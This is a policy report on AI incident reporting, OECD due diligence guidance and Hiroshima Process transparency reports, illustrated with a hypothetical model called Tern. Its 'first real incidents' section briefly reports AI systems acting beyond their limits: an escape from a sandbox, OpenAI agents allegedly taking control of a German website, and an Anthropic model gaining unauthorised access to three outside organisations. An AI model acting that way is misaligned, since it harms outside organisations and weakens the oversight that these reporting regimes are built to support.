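| What the model directly or indirectly led to | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's parameters | 5 days |
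| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The time limit runs from when the company learns that its model was involved or reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. A company has longer to report a death than a cyber breach, possibly because an attack can spread to other targets within days, so the authorities need an early warning.

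After the initial report, the company sends an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. An incident is resolved when the company has taken steps to remedy the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks.

In an invented example, a gang uses Tern to attack hospitals:

| Date | What happens | What the developer must do |
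|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The gang locks the files of 12 hospitals and destroys their backups | Nothing yet, because it does not know about Tern's role |
| 8 March | Police send the developer evidence that the gang used Tern to write the attack program | Start counting the days |
| 10 March | The hospitals confirm that they cannot recover their records | Send the initial report, two days after learning of Tern's involvement |
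| 12 March | The developer learns that a patient died because doctors could not see an allergy record | Report the death by 18 March, ten days after learning of Tern's involvement |
| 7 April and 5 May | The investigation continues | Send updates |
| 20 May | The developer has fixed its filter, reassessed the risk and done what it can for the hospitals | Treat the incident as resolved |
| 19 July | Sixty days have passed | Send the final report by this date |

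If the backups had survived and the hospitals had recovered within a week, the disruption might not have been "irreversible". The developer would then have had until 13 March to report a serious cybersecurity breach. A cautious company would use the shorter deadline whenever it was unsure which one applied.

The initial report covers what the developer already knows: the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, the developer's response and any advice for the authorities. The final report must add an analysis of the root cause, including the gang's prompts and how they got past the filter, and describe related patterns in Tern's use, such as earlier failed attempts. Much of this information could disappear within weeks, so the developer has to collect it before an incident occurs. It must keep its records of the incident for at least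 five years.

If the filter had stopped the gang at the last step, the case would have been a near miss, which the Code does not require developers to report separately. The developer would have to consider it when reassessing Tern's risks, but the AI Office might not hear about it for months. Near misses are a valuable source of warnings in other industries because they are much more common than disasters.

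### The OECD's common framework

The OECD published a common framework for reporting AI incidents in February 2025. It has 29 criteria for describing an incident, which countries can adapt to their own laws. Its purpose is to make records comparable. If the gang in the example had also attacked hospitals in Canada and Japan, officials in all three places could describe the harm and the AI system in the same way, making it easier to notice that the attacks were connected. Unlike the EU Code, the framework does not require companies to report incidents or meet deadlines.

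Few governments had binding rules when the framework appeared. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the EU had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI by July 2025. Some US states have since passed their own laws.

The EU intends to use the OECD's work mainly for high-risk AI systems, which have a separate reporting duty under the Act. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* covers these systems and seeks alignment with the OECD framework. The Commission's draft, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), promises this alignment "wherever possible" and treats reporting by providers of general-purpose models separately. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Commission published another template for those providers, based on the Code, on 4 November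 2025.

One accident could therefore lead to two reports. If a hospital's software for sorting emergency patients ran on Tern and gave a fatal recommendation, the software's provider would report to national authorities and Tern's developer would report to the AI Office. Someone would have to match the two reports, and a shared format would make that easier.

### The first real incidents

The AI Office already has several cases to deal with, including the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI told it about. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required a report in that case but might not in future ones.

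The uncertainty has also affected the reporting of a security incident known as RubyGems. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI filed no formal report. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv added that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. In September 2026, the Commission was also investigating claims that thousands of OpenAI agents had taken control of a German website in May. A spokesperson said the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026).

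The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about incidents that summer after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The Anthropic case involved a model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents.

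In November, Uuk reported that the Commission had asked the two companies for more details, including how many incidents there had been and where they had affected the EU. Some of these incidents may have been too minor to require a report, but if the Commission has to ask how many there were, the reporting system is not yet giving it complete information.

### What experts recommended in 2024

The EU Code requires many of the measures that experts favoured before it existed. In 2024, the survey *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* asked 76 experts about 27 measures and four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, weapons such as biological ones, and discrimination. The survey identified eight priority measures. The table shows the share of experts who agreed that a measure would be effective, as a range from the risk with the least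 agreement to the risk with the most.

| Measure | Experts who agreed | What the EU Code requires |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents, near misses and security threats | 70–91% | Reports on serious incidents, but no separate reports on near misses |
| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% | Full assessment |
| Outside audit of the model before release | 62–87% | Outside evaluation, with two exceptions |
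| Outside assessment of how the company tests | 63–83% | Outside assurance "as appropriate" |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75% | A healthy risk culture, with no retaliation as one example |
| Governance structures such as risk committees and internal audit | 59–79% | The four responsibilities |
| Limits on risk set by a third party | 51–78% | Limits set by the company itself |
| Input and output filters | 51–84% | Appropriate safeguards, with filters as one example |

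The experts assumed that the law would require the measures, that companies would carry them out well and that competent regulators would oversee them. Their answers are therefore weaker evidence for voluntary or poorly enforced measures. Only 7.9% of the experts worked in industry, where people might have had more doubts about whether the measures were practical. The survey also collected opinions and did not test how well the measures work.

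The EU Code adopted externally set risk limits less than any other measure, and they were also among the more contested measures in the survey. Written provisions for audits have advanced further than actual auditing. The Future of Life Institute noted in 2026 that leading companies' frameworks sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits.

### Confidential or public reports

Reports under the Code are mostly confidential. EU law protects the information that companies give the AI Office, and the Code does not require them to publish incident reports. Companies must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, but only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. Tern's developer could therefore meet every deadline after the hospital attack without telling the public that the gang had used its model.

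The company can be much more specific in a confidential report. The exact prompts that got past Tern's filter would help the AI Office understand the failure, but publishing them before the developer had fixed it would help other criminals repeat the attack. Staff may also be more candid if they do not expect their words to appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. The Code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which is meant to encourage such candor.

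Public reports let more people look for mistakes. After the Hugging Face incident, outside experts asked how hard the sandbox had been to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice the breach and whether there had been earlier warnings. Arnold and Llerena consider this public discussion invaluable and note that some of the questions came from employees of OpenAI and its competitors. The AI Office's small staff cannot match that range of expertise. The office could also fail to act on a report without anyone outside knowing.

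When reporting is purely voluntary, the companies that disclose the most tend to attract the most criticism. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) records that Anthropic regularly publishes accounts of how people have misused its models. A company that publishes nothing may look safer. Mandatory reporting reduces this disadvantage because every company has to disclose the same kinds of events.

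Developers and governments can also share information without publishing it. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities. The AI Act lets the EU share confidential information with countries outside it under suitable agreements, and Arnold and Llerena recommend that the United States use this provision. But these exchanges would still leave out researchers, smaller developers and hospitals.

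A company could resolve much of the conflict by sending the AI Office a full confidential report within days and publishing a summary once it had fixed the fault. The summary would describe the harm, the safeguard that failed and the correction, but leave out the prompts. Some details, such as methods for making weapons, would need to stay secret for longer because they remain dangerous after a developer has fixed its own model. Publishing only anonymous totals would protect companies better, but with so few providers, readers could often guess which one was responsible. Totals would also be of little use to another hospital trying to find out whether the same gang had already entered its network.

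## Due diligence along the AI value chain

The EU Code puts almost all of its duties on the developer. But if a hospital's chatbot harms a patient, the fault may lie with the firm that adapted the model, the hospital that ran it, or several companies at once. The OECD's 2026 due diligence guidance is for all of them. It also covers what companies owe to people they have harmed, which the other main instruments barely address.

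### Two older texts and three groups of companies

The guidance combines two earlier OECD texts. It takes its six steps from the Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, which governments adopted in 1976 as recommendations to companies on matters such as workers' rights, consumer protection and the environment. Its goal of AI that is fair, transparent, secure and accountable, among other qualities, comes from the AI Principles. According to Abelson and Bijelic's *The OECD's new responsible AI guidance* (2026), all OECD members, 17 partner governments and the EU back the guidance.

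The OECD addresses three groups:

- **Suppliers of inputs** provide what developers need, such as data, labelling, code, chips, cloud computing and money.
- **Developers and operators** design, build, adapt, test, release or run AI systems.
- **Users** are companies in any industry that use AI in their work, products or services.

A hospital that buys a chatbot is a user, but if it retrains the underlying model for its own patients, it also becomes a developer. Most of the practical advice in the guidance is for developers and operators. The guidance does not cover mining raw materials or manufacturing hardware components, for which the OECD has separate guidance.

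The OECD and the EU use "deploy" differently. The OECD uses it to mean making a system available to others, so the EU's deployers mostly correspond to the OECD's users.

### The six steps

Companies are meant to work on all six steps at once and keep returning to them. The OECD gives examples of what to do at each step but does not intend them as a checklist. The developer of Tern, the hypothetical language model from the earlier sections, could apply them like this:

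1. **Embed responsible conduct in policies and management.** The company screens business customers before it signs a contract with them. It asks, for instance, whether a customer has its own process for dealing with harm.
2. **Identify and assess harms.** Thousands of firms may build products on Tern, too many to examine one by one. The company decides which kinds of use could do the most serious or most likely harm, and sets criteria that flag those sales for investigation before it approves them. Medical advice would be an obvious candidate.
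3. **Stop, prevent or reduce harms.** If the company is not confident that it can train a safe model at the size it planned, it trains a smaller or weaker one.
4. **Track results.** Staff test Tern in conditions similar to those in which customers use it, and periodically check whether customers have made the changes they promised.
5. **Communicate.** The company publishes information about incidents and about attempts to get around Tern's safeguards. The OECD singles out incidents with general-purpose AI here. Answers to the Hiroshima questionnaire could supply part of this information.
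6. **Provide remedy or help others to provide it.** The company takes part in a process through which people harmed by Tern can complain and seek redress.

Throughout due diligence, the OECD wants companies to consult the people their systems may affect, especially workers and the most vulnerable. It suggests that a developer of medical AI might learn from doctors and patient groups that they would rather understand the system's answers than have slightly more accurate ones. But consultation takes time, and a large company may have hundreds of AI systems. The OECD accepts that consulting people about each product may be practical only for some high-risk uses.

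Under each step, the OECD lists related provisions in other frameworks. The list for the first step has 18 entries, including the Hiroshima Code, the AI Act and NIST's framework. The list for remedy has seven entries and includes none of those three. The lists are not a full comparison, but they support the OECD's claim that its approach fills a gap on remedy.

### Causing, contributing to and being linked to a harm

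What a company should do about a harm depends on how it is involved. The OECD distinguishes three kinds of involvement.

A company **causes** a harm when the harm results from its own activities. In one of the OECD's examples, a company trains a generative model on its users' private data without properly informing them, and the model reveals some of this data in its answers. The company should stop the harm, prevent it from happening again and provide remedy.

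A company **contributes** to a harm if its activities and those of others together cause the harm, or if it causes, helps or encourages someone else to do harm. The contribution must be substantial. The OECD gives the example of a company that sells employee-monitoring software to a warehouse operator that was reportedly fined for unlawful union busting. The operator uses the software to find and dismiss workers who are organising a union. The seller has contributed because it designed a tool whose intended use was likely to do harm, left out adequate safeguards and sold it to a customer with a bad record. If a university had bought the same software for a study and then secretly monitored its own staff, the seller would not have contributed, since it had no particular reason to expect the misuse. A company that contributes should end its contribution, remedy its part of the harm and put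 pressure on the others involved.

A harm is **directly linked** to a company if a business partner causes it and it is connected with the company's own products, services or operations. Suppose a developer of skin cancer detection software buys labelled images from a supplier whose workers suffer psychologically from looking at thousands of graphic pictures. The developer did not cause their distress and does not have to provide remedy itself, but it should use its influence, which the OECD calls "leverage", to get the supplier to protect them.

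A company's involvement in a harm can change over time. If the cancer software developer keeps buying from the supplier and does nothing about the working conditions, it may eventually be contributing to the harm.

### A chatbot gives dangerous advice

In a hypothetical case, a software firm retrains Tern to sound more reassuring and turns it into a chatbot for patients who have just left hospital. A private hospital, part of an international group, offers the chatbot to its patients. One patient, who takes warfarin to prevent blood clots, asks whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. The chatbot tells her that it is safe. The combination can cause severe bleeding, and she spends nine days in hospital.

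An inquiry finds that the original version of Tern warned users about this combination. The software firm's retraining had weakened the warning, and the firm had tested the chatbot's tone but not its advice about medicines. Nurses had reported two similar mistakes to the hospital's managers, who left the chatbot running.

| Company | Its part in the harm | Likely involvement | What the OECD expects |
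|---|---|---|---|
| Software firm | Weakened the warning and did not test advice about medicines | Caused it | Stop the harm, prevent a repeat and provide remedy |
| Hospital | Ignored the nurses' reports | Contributed to it | Act on such reports, remedy its part of the harm and press the firm to correct the chatbot |
| Tern's developer | Supplied a model that originally gave the right warning | Directly linked to it | Press the firm to correct the chatbot and provide remedy |

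Different facts would change these judgements. If the hospital had tested the chatbot carefully and received no reports of mistakes, it might only be linked to the harm. Tern's developer would probably have contributed if it had advertised the model for medical use knowing that it often missed dangerous drug combinations. The developer would have caused the harm if the patient had received the same answer from its own app.

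The OECD describes five forms of remedy. *Restitution* returns people to the position they would have been in without the harm, but nothing can undo the patient's nine days in hospital. The software firm and the hospital could still offer *compensation* for her medical costs and lost earnings, and *rehabilitation* through follow-up care. *Satisfaction* would include an apology and an honest account of what went wrong. A *guarantee of non-repetition* could mean shutting the chatbot down. The OECD would expect extensive testing before any relaunch, ideally with outsiders taking part.

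Under the guidance, each company should remedy its own part of the harm, but there is no formula for dividing the cost. If the software firm went bankrupt, the hospital could pay what it considered its share and leave the patient without the rest. A court might decide differently, since the guidance does not determine legal liability.

Companies also assess their own involvement. Tern's developer has a financial reason to conclude that it was only linked to the harm, because it would then owe the patient nothing under the guidance. Its lawyers could present almost any failure to warn customers as too minor to count as a contribution. The three categories are most useful when an independent party applies them or when the company has to publish its reasoning.

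### How much influence companies have

Tern's developer has considerable leverage over the software firm. It could set a deadline for correcting the chatbot, require medical testing in its contract, or suspend the firm's access to the model. The OECD mentions withholding updates, customer support and the servers a product needs to run. But if the developer had published Tern's parameters, the firm could keep using its own copy.

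Cutting off access can also harm other patients, who may depend on the chatbot at night when no nurse is available. The OECD treats ending a business relationship as a last resort, for when attempts to reduce the harm have failed, the company sees no workable way to reduce it, or the harm is very severe. It wants companies to consider who would suffer if they left.

The hospital has much less influence over Tern's developer because it is one small customer among thousands. The OECD acknowledges that leaving a developer of general-purpose AI may be difficult or impossible because there are so few of them. A hospital in this position should keep monitoring the relationship and reconsider it when circumstances change. It could also join other hospitals in demanding better testing, as long as they respect competition law.

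Investors can have more influence, particularly when a company is young and needs money. The OECD cites a coalition of investors that began contacting companies in 2022 about their lack of public AI principles. By 2023, the coalition had helped persuade 14 more companies to publish principles, bringing the total to 47 of the 150 companies in a benchmark. However, publishing principles takes little effort, and the figures do not show whether these companies changed their products.

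The OECD suggests saving effort by concentrating on "control points", which are companies that many others depend on, such as chip makers and developers of foundation models. If an association of hospitals confirmed that Tern's developer carried out proper due diligence, each hospital would have less to check. That confirmation would not have protected the patient, because the fault arose after the model left the developer. A hospital that relies on checks of the original model still has to test the product it buys.

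### Complaints to National Contact Points

The 52 governments that adhere to the Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises must each set up a National Contact Point, an office that promotes the Guidelines and hears complaints about companies. Anyone can complain to the office of a country the company operates in or from, even if the harm happened elsewhere.

The OECD's *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct* (2026), an annual report on the offices' work, describes how they handle complaints. If a complaint involves more than one country, the offices first agree on which will lead. The lead office decides whether the complaint deserves further examination. If it does, the office offers to help the two sides reach an agreement, usually through mediation. It then publishes a final statement, which may include recommendations and, in some countries, a finding on whether the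 company observed the Guidelines. Later it is supposed to check what the company has done.

A company can refuse to take part in the procedure, which is not a court case. The offices can embarrass a company with a critical statement, but the patient in the example could not rely on them to obtain compensation. They might also not accept her complaint. Of the complaints they closed in 2025, the offices had accepted 39% of those from individuals and 86% of those from non-governmental organisations. The OECD suggests that individuals may have trouble building a viable case or may not understand what the offices can do, so she would be wise to seek help from a patients' group.

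| Complaints in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| New complaints | 120, more than double the previous record of 58 |
| Complaints closed | 56 |
| Closed complaints that the offices had accepted | 30 |
| Agreements | 7 |
| Average length of a concluded case | About 29 months, against a target of 12 to 14 |

The patient would also have to work out which companies she could complain about. The Guidelines apply to multinational enterprises, a term they define only loosely. The hospital would probably qualify because it belongs to an international group, but a purely local public hospital might not. Tern's developer may be based abroad. Fifteen cases closed in 2025 involved a complaint against a company from one adhering country about events in another. The office in the company's home country led about two-thirds of them. The United States office would usually lead complaints about the largest American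 developers.

Companies from countries that do not adhere to the Guidelines can still face complaints under them. The French office took up a complaint about Shein, a Chinese-Singaporean clothing retailer, because the company sold products in France. In September 2025, the office found that Shein had failed to observe several parts of the Guidelines, a finding Shein disputed. A Chinese AI developer with operations in an adhering country could face a similar complaint.

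The closest thing to an AI case in the annual report concerns Uber. In April 2021, an international alliance of drivers' organisations complained to the Dutch office about pay, safety and the way Uber blocked drivers from its app. The two sides could not agree on mediation terms. In May 2025, the office found that Uber's practices for deactivating drivers did not meet the Guidelines' requirements for transparency, non-discrimination and effective complaint procedures. It cited the risks of algorithmic decisions and allegations of racial bias. It also criticised Uber's due diligence on drivers' earnings and how little say drivers had in decisions that affected them.

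The Uber case did not involve a general-purpose model, but an office could apply the same reasoning to one. A company that used a language model to reject job applicants, for example, would have to explain the decisions and offer a way to challenge them. The case took four years, and a delay that long is a serious weakness for AI complaints. By the time an office ruled on Tern, the developer would probably have replaced it several times, so the ruling would be useful mainly for its general principles.

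Another case shows that a company may still have responsibilities after it leaves a market. Telenor, a Norwegian telecommunications company, sold its business in Myanmar to a Lebanese investment group, and 474 civil society organisations complained about how it had handled the sale. In December 2025, the Norwegian office found that Telenor had not done enough continuing due diligence and should take an active part in remedy. It recommended further work on a scheme to support people in Myanmar whose digital records put them at risk. An AI company that sold a chatbot business along with its users' conversations could face similar questions.

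Follow-up is another weakness. The offices planned it for sixteen cases that they concluded in 2024, but they reported on only six cases in 2025. In two of these the company had carried out all the recommendations, in two it had carried out none, and in the other two the office drew no conclusion.

OECD Watch's *Annual analysis of community and NGO-led National Contact Point complaints* (2026) also finds that the offices' performance varies between countries. OECD Watch, which represents civil society at the OECD, credits many complaints with contributing to remedy or to changes in business practices. But it argues that voluntary standards do not make companies act responsibly and that governments need to pass binding rules. The acceptance and follow-up figures support at least part of this argument, since the offices may decline to hear justified complaints and companies may do nothing when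 they lose.

### Should the guidance list the harms?

OECD Watch was disappointed with the AI guidance, mainly because it does not set out the many ways in which AI can harm human rights, workers, the environment, competition and society. It also objects that the OECD did not draw attention to governments' use of AI, including possible misuse by repressive governments, or state plainly where other AI laws and standards fall short on consultation and remedy. OECD Watch still considers the guidance useful because the text applies the six due diligence steps to AI, covers the whole value chain and emphasises consulting affected people. It recommends that campaigners cite the guidance in complaints.

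Trade unions had similar objections. Petterson reports that the Trade Union Advisory Committee to the OECD wanted specific recommendations on risks such as violations of labour rights, and recognition that collective agreements can help regulate AI.

The OECD deliberately left out a full list of risks. It calls its approach "risk-agnostic" and says this will keep the guidance "evergreen" as people learn more about AI. Each company should identify its own main risks, using other frameworks for ideas. Abelson and Bijelic say this flexibility helps companies that have to follow several frameworks at once. The references to other texts could help a company that sells in Japan, Singapore and the EU see where the same work applies to several frameworks, and avoid rebuilding its systems for each market. However, the OECD warns companies not to treat the guidance as a blueprint for complying with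 the law.

The critics somewhat understate what the text contains. The OECD mentions data centres that use too much water, distress among data labellers, and biased welfare systems that cut off thousands of families. It tells companies to avoid contributing to the use of AI against peaceful protest, and to consider staying out of countries where they cannot respect human rights. But these examples are scattered through a long document, so a bank that has never thought about data labellers could read the sections for users of AI and still overlook them.

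The OECD could have listed a few harms that every company must consider without making the guidance outdated, as long as it allowed for additions. The EU Code does this with its four specified risks. The OECD could have chosen different ones, such as exploitation of data workers, discrimination, loss of privacy and environmental damage, and let companies conclude that some were not significant in their case. A list would also help people who bring complaints, because a company could not easily claim that it had never thought of a listed harm.

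### The promised online tool and early use

The OECD planned to supply some of the missing detail through an online tool, with examples for particular risks and types of company. Australia's National Contact Point announced that the tool would launch between 29 June and 3 July 2026, during the Guidelines' 50th anniversary celebrations. The OECD's advance agenda for the event included the launch of a different tool, which helps governments find examples of policies on responsible business. The OECD also published an AI policy toolkit in June, also for governments. The tool for companies does not appear to have been released by early December 2026, so OECD Watch's criticism about missing detail remains largely unanswered.

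There is also little public evidence yet that companies are using the guidance, which is less than a year old. Some may be applying the six steps without mentioning the guidance, since the process has existed for years. The OECD has published a Korean translation with a partner in South Korea, which may help the guidance reach more companies.

Experience with that general process suggests that remedy will be the hardest part. The OECD's *Responsible Business Outlook 2026* examined what the world's 10,000 largest listed companies report about their conduct:

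| Practice | Share of companies that report it |
|---|---|
| A public commitment on at least one aspect of responsible business | 69% |
| A formal complaints procedure for human rights | 17% |
| A commitment to provide remedy for harm to human rights | 10% |
| Consulting affected people and other stakeholders on human rights | 8% |

These figures cover all industries and depend on what companies choose to disclose, so actual practice may be somewhat better. Even so, at most of these companies, a patient harmed by a chatbot would find a published commitment to responsible business but no formal procedure for a human rights complaint.

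## Public reporting under the Hiroshima Process

Companies mostly decide for themselves what to publish about how they manage risk, which makes them hard to compare. The Hiroshima reporting framework gives them a common set of questions to answer publicly about how they apply the Hiroshima Code. By late November 2026, the OECD had published 60 reports.

### Who can report and what they answer

The framework is open to organisations that develop or deploy advanced AI systems. The OECD uses this term for machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology. This definition covers almost all AI, which is why a South Korean school, Fayston Preparatory School, could report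 alongside Google and Microsoft.

The location requirement is stricter. An organisation must come from an OECD member country, a member of the Global Partnership on AI (a group of governments that works through the OECD) or a jurisdiction that adheres to the OECD AI Principles. Bogen and colleagues list 13 countries whose governments support the Hiroshima Process but whose organisations could not report in January 2026, although they were unsure about three that belong to the EU. The 13 include the United Arab Emirates, home of the Technology Innovation Institute, which signed the Seoul commitments. The OECD lists no report from a Chinese company.

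Version 1 of the questionnaire had 39 questions under seven themes.

| Theme | Questions | Example of what the OECD asked |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | How the organisation tests whether a system is ready to leave development |
| Risk management and information security | 8 | How it protects the parameters of unreleased models |
| Transparency about advanced AI systems | 5 | Whether it publishes clear documents on what its systems can and cannot do |
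| Governance and incident management | 8 | Whether it shares information about incidents, and how |
| Content authentication and provenance | 2 | Whether users can recognise AI-generated content |
| Research and investment in safety | 4 | What it does to reduce social, economic and environmental risks |
| Human and global interests | 4 | Whether it supports education about AI |

Nearly all the questions were open-ended, with no set format and no page limit. An organisation could write about one model, the whole company or both, in as much detail as it liked.

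The themes cover most of the risk management cycle, but none of the 39 questions directly asked how much risk an organisation was willing to accept or what it did for people its systems had harmed.

### Publication without checks

The OECD publishes each report in full under the name of the organisation that submitted it. According to its disclaimer, the OECD does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" reports before publication. The submitting organisation is responsible for the report's accuracy and must leave out confidential information. Participants can also receive recognition under the "HAIP Brand", named after the Hiroshima AI Process. The OECD warns that this recognition neither endorses their practices nor certifies that they follow the Hiroshima Code, but a customer who saw the brand without the disclaimer could easily mistake it for an endorsement or certification.

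If the developer of Tern, the hypothetical language model from the earlier sections, wrote a report under the Hiroshima Process, anyone could read it, but no official would be responsible for questioning its contents. The EU Code's Model Report, by contrast, is confidential, but the AI Office can question it.

### From the pilot to the first 25 reports

The OECD piloted the questionnaire with twenty organisations from ten countries. According to a timeline in *Hiroshima AI Process*, from the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), the pilot ran from 9 July to 6 September 2024.

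The OECD launched the framework on 7 February 2025 and set 15 April as the first deadline. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application* names 13 companies that had promised to report, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Twelve of them reported that spring, and Amazon followed at the end of October.

Publications on the framework give the number of reports in 2025 as 19, 20, 24 or 25. The dates on the OECD's list show that each figure was correct at a different time.

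| Date in 2025 | Reports so far | Added since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 23 April | 19 | First round |
| 28 May | 20 | TELUS Digital |
| 18 November | 24 | Milestone, Amazon, Hitachi and ABEJA |
| 29 December | 25 | Infosys |

The OECD's November 2026 blog post *Inside AI risk management* states that the OECD analysed 25 reports in its 2025 study, but only 20 reports existed when the study came out in September 2025.

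### How three groups of researchers studied the reports

The first study, the OECD's own *How are AI developers managing risks?*, compared the 20 available reports theme by theme. It found that organisations identified and evaluated risks in many different ways, and that many were developing more sophisticated methods, such as adversarial testing and AI tools that help staff understand a model's behaviour. In a press release about the study, the OECD (2025) added that larger technology firms tended to have more advanced practices, particularly for risks to society as a whole. This may be true, but the study relied on what the companies had written, and larger firms have more people to write a good report.

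To find out why organisations took part, researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of the first 19 participants and held a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025 with people from different sectors, according to the OECD's *The HAIP reporting framework*. Most of the 11 were Japanese, and four were American. Their motives varied. In the University of Tokyo's *HAIP Handbook* (2026), Muneki Nemoto of NTT, a telecommunications company that took part, explains that his company treats AI risk management as something to work on with other companies rather than compete over. NTT had joined the international task force that helped the OECD design the framework.

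Another motive is commercial. A speaker at a November 2025 event recorded by the University of Tokyo (2026) said the hope behind the framework was to create a virtuous cycle in which openness builds trust, which brings business.

Both studies covered only organisations that had chosen to report, so they could reveal little about why others did not. To address this gap, Bogen and colleagues read the 24 reports submitted by late November 2025, interviewed people who had designed, used or observed the framework, and ran a survey that also reached people who knew little about it. Researchers were the largest group among the 110 respondents. About half of all respondents had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail. Awareness is probably lower in the industry at large, because the survey recruited people through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, where those interested in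 AI governance were more likely to see it.

Bogen and colleagues also disclose that Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which had all submitted reports, give money to Brookings, and that one of the study's ten contributors had moved to Amazon Web Services by the time it appeared. These connections do not seem to have made the study especially gentle with large developers, since some of its sharpest criticism concerns them.

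### What the 2025 reports contained

The 24 reports came from eight countries, with nine from Japan and seven from the United States. Eighteen of the reporting organisations had at least 250 employees and three had fewer than ten. The organisations included model developers, telecommunications operators, consultancies and a data services provider.

The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Microsoft's was the longest, and half had 17 pages or fewer, according to Bogen and colleagues' table of submissions. Length was a poor guide to content. TELUS Digital submitted the second-longest report, at 43 pages, although it marked several sections as not applicable because it did not deploy advanced AI systems.

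Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices in their reports, ten combined company policies with details of particular models, and one focused on models. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six mainly as deployers, while the rest mixed the two or took another approach.

Suppose a hospital group is choosing between Tern, whose developer has reported on the whole company, and a rival model, whose developer has reported mostly on one model. The group might learn that Tern's developer has a risk committee and that the rival's developer hired outsiders to attack its model. It could not tell whether the rival's developer also has a risk committee, or whether any outsiders have attacked Tern.

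Bogen and colleagues found two weaknesses that would remain even if every organisation had covered the same topics. First, organisations described their red-teaming and safety tests but rarely gave error rates, benchmark scores or other quantitative results that would let a reader judge whether the tests worked. Second, most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they were planning or trying out. A sentence such as "we apply a layered approach to testing before release" could come from a company that tests every model thoroughly or from one that has just started a trial with a single product.

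The answers lacked detail partly because of how the questions were worded. Many took the form "does your organisation do this?", so a company could answer truthfully by saying it had a policy. On privacy, for instance, companies tended to confirm that they had policies and practices but gave little detail on how they removed personal information from training data or stopped a model from revealing what users had typed.

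Small developers often wrote in detail about testing and risk assessment, where they had technical strengths, but had little to say about governance. Some used the report partly as advertising. Companies that build on other firms' models could not see how the original developer had chosen its data or reduced its risks.

### One question, two developers

Anthropic and OpenAI submitted their 2025 reports on 15 April. Both answered the same opening question about how they define and classify risks.

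In Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the answer is one sentence that directs readers to the "Risk Identification" section of the company's Transparency Hub, a set of pages on its website. Of the company's 39 answers, 36 direct readers to other pages, and one of the remaining three consists only of the word "yes".

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes two capability levels. A model at the "High" level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level needs them before further development. OpenAI also sorts risks into those it can accept, those it must reduce and those it will not accept. The report lists eight areas the company focuses on in particular, including privacy and the risk of models helping with biological attacks.

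OpenAI's answer is more useful to someone who reads only the report. The company writes that it compares risks with "defined risk thresholds" but still leaves out the most important fact, which is what those thresholds are.

OpenAI's answer on testing is more specific. Before releasing GPT-4o, the company worked with more than 100 outside testers, who came from 29 countries and together spoke 45 languages. An auditor could check these figures, but they measure the effort put into testing. The answer omits how often the testers got harmful results out of the model.

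Anthropic's links save duplicated work, and the linked pages may be more detailed than anything a company would write for the OECD. But the links also make it very hard to track the company from year to year. In April 2025, Anthropic referred readers to a section called "Post-Deployment Monitoring" for an explanation of how it handled reported incidents. In the 2026 version of that section, in Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments*, the company says it regularly updates its usage policy and its methods of detecting misuse, and that outsiders can report security flaws through an online form. Readers who look up the section from the 2025 report now find the 2026 answer. Unless they have kept a copy of the old page, they cannot tell whether Anthropic has changed its practices, its description of them, or neither.

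About a third of the 24 reports used links extensively. Bogen and colleagues found that this was most common among large companies, which already publish a lot about themselves. The companies best able to give detailed answers sometimes gave the least detail in the report itself. Bogen and colleagues suggest that companies copy the relevant text into the report, even if it is already on their website, so that each report preserves a record as of its date.

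### Version 2.0

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the questionnaire on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. The OECD (2026) wanted to simplify the questionnaire and attract more small and medium-sized enterprises. The new version distinguishes between model developers, application developers and deployers, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to its role. It also has questions about AI agents. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* points out that many of the questions overlap with EU requirements, and that signatories of the EU Code can reuse much of the same evidence.

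In version 2.0, organisations answer several questions by ticking boxes and then explaining their answers in their own words. To find out how many organisations let outsiders test their systems before release, an OECD analyst using version 1 would have had to read every report and decide whether a vague sentence about "working with external partners" counted. The analyst can now count the ticks first and read the explanations afterwards.

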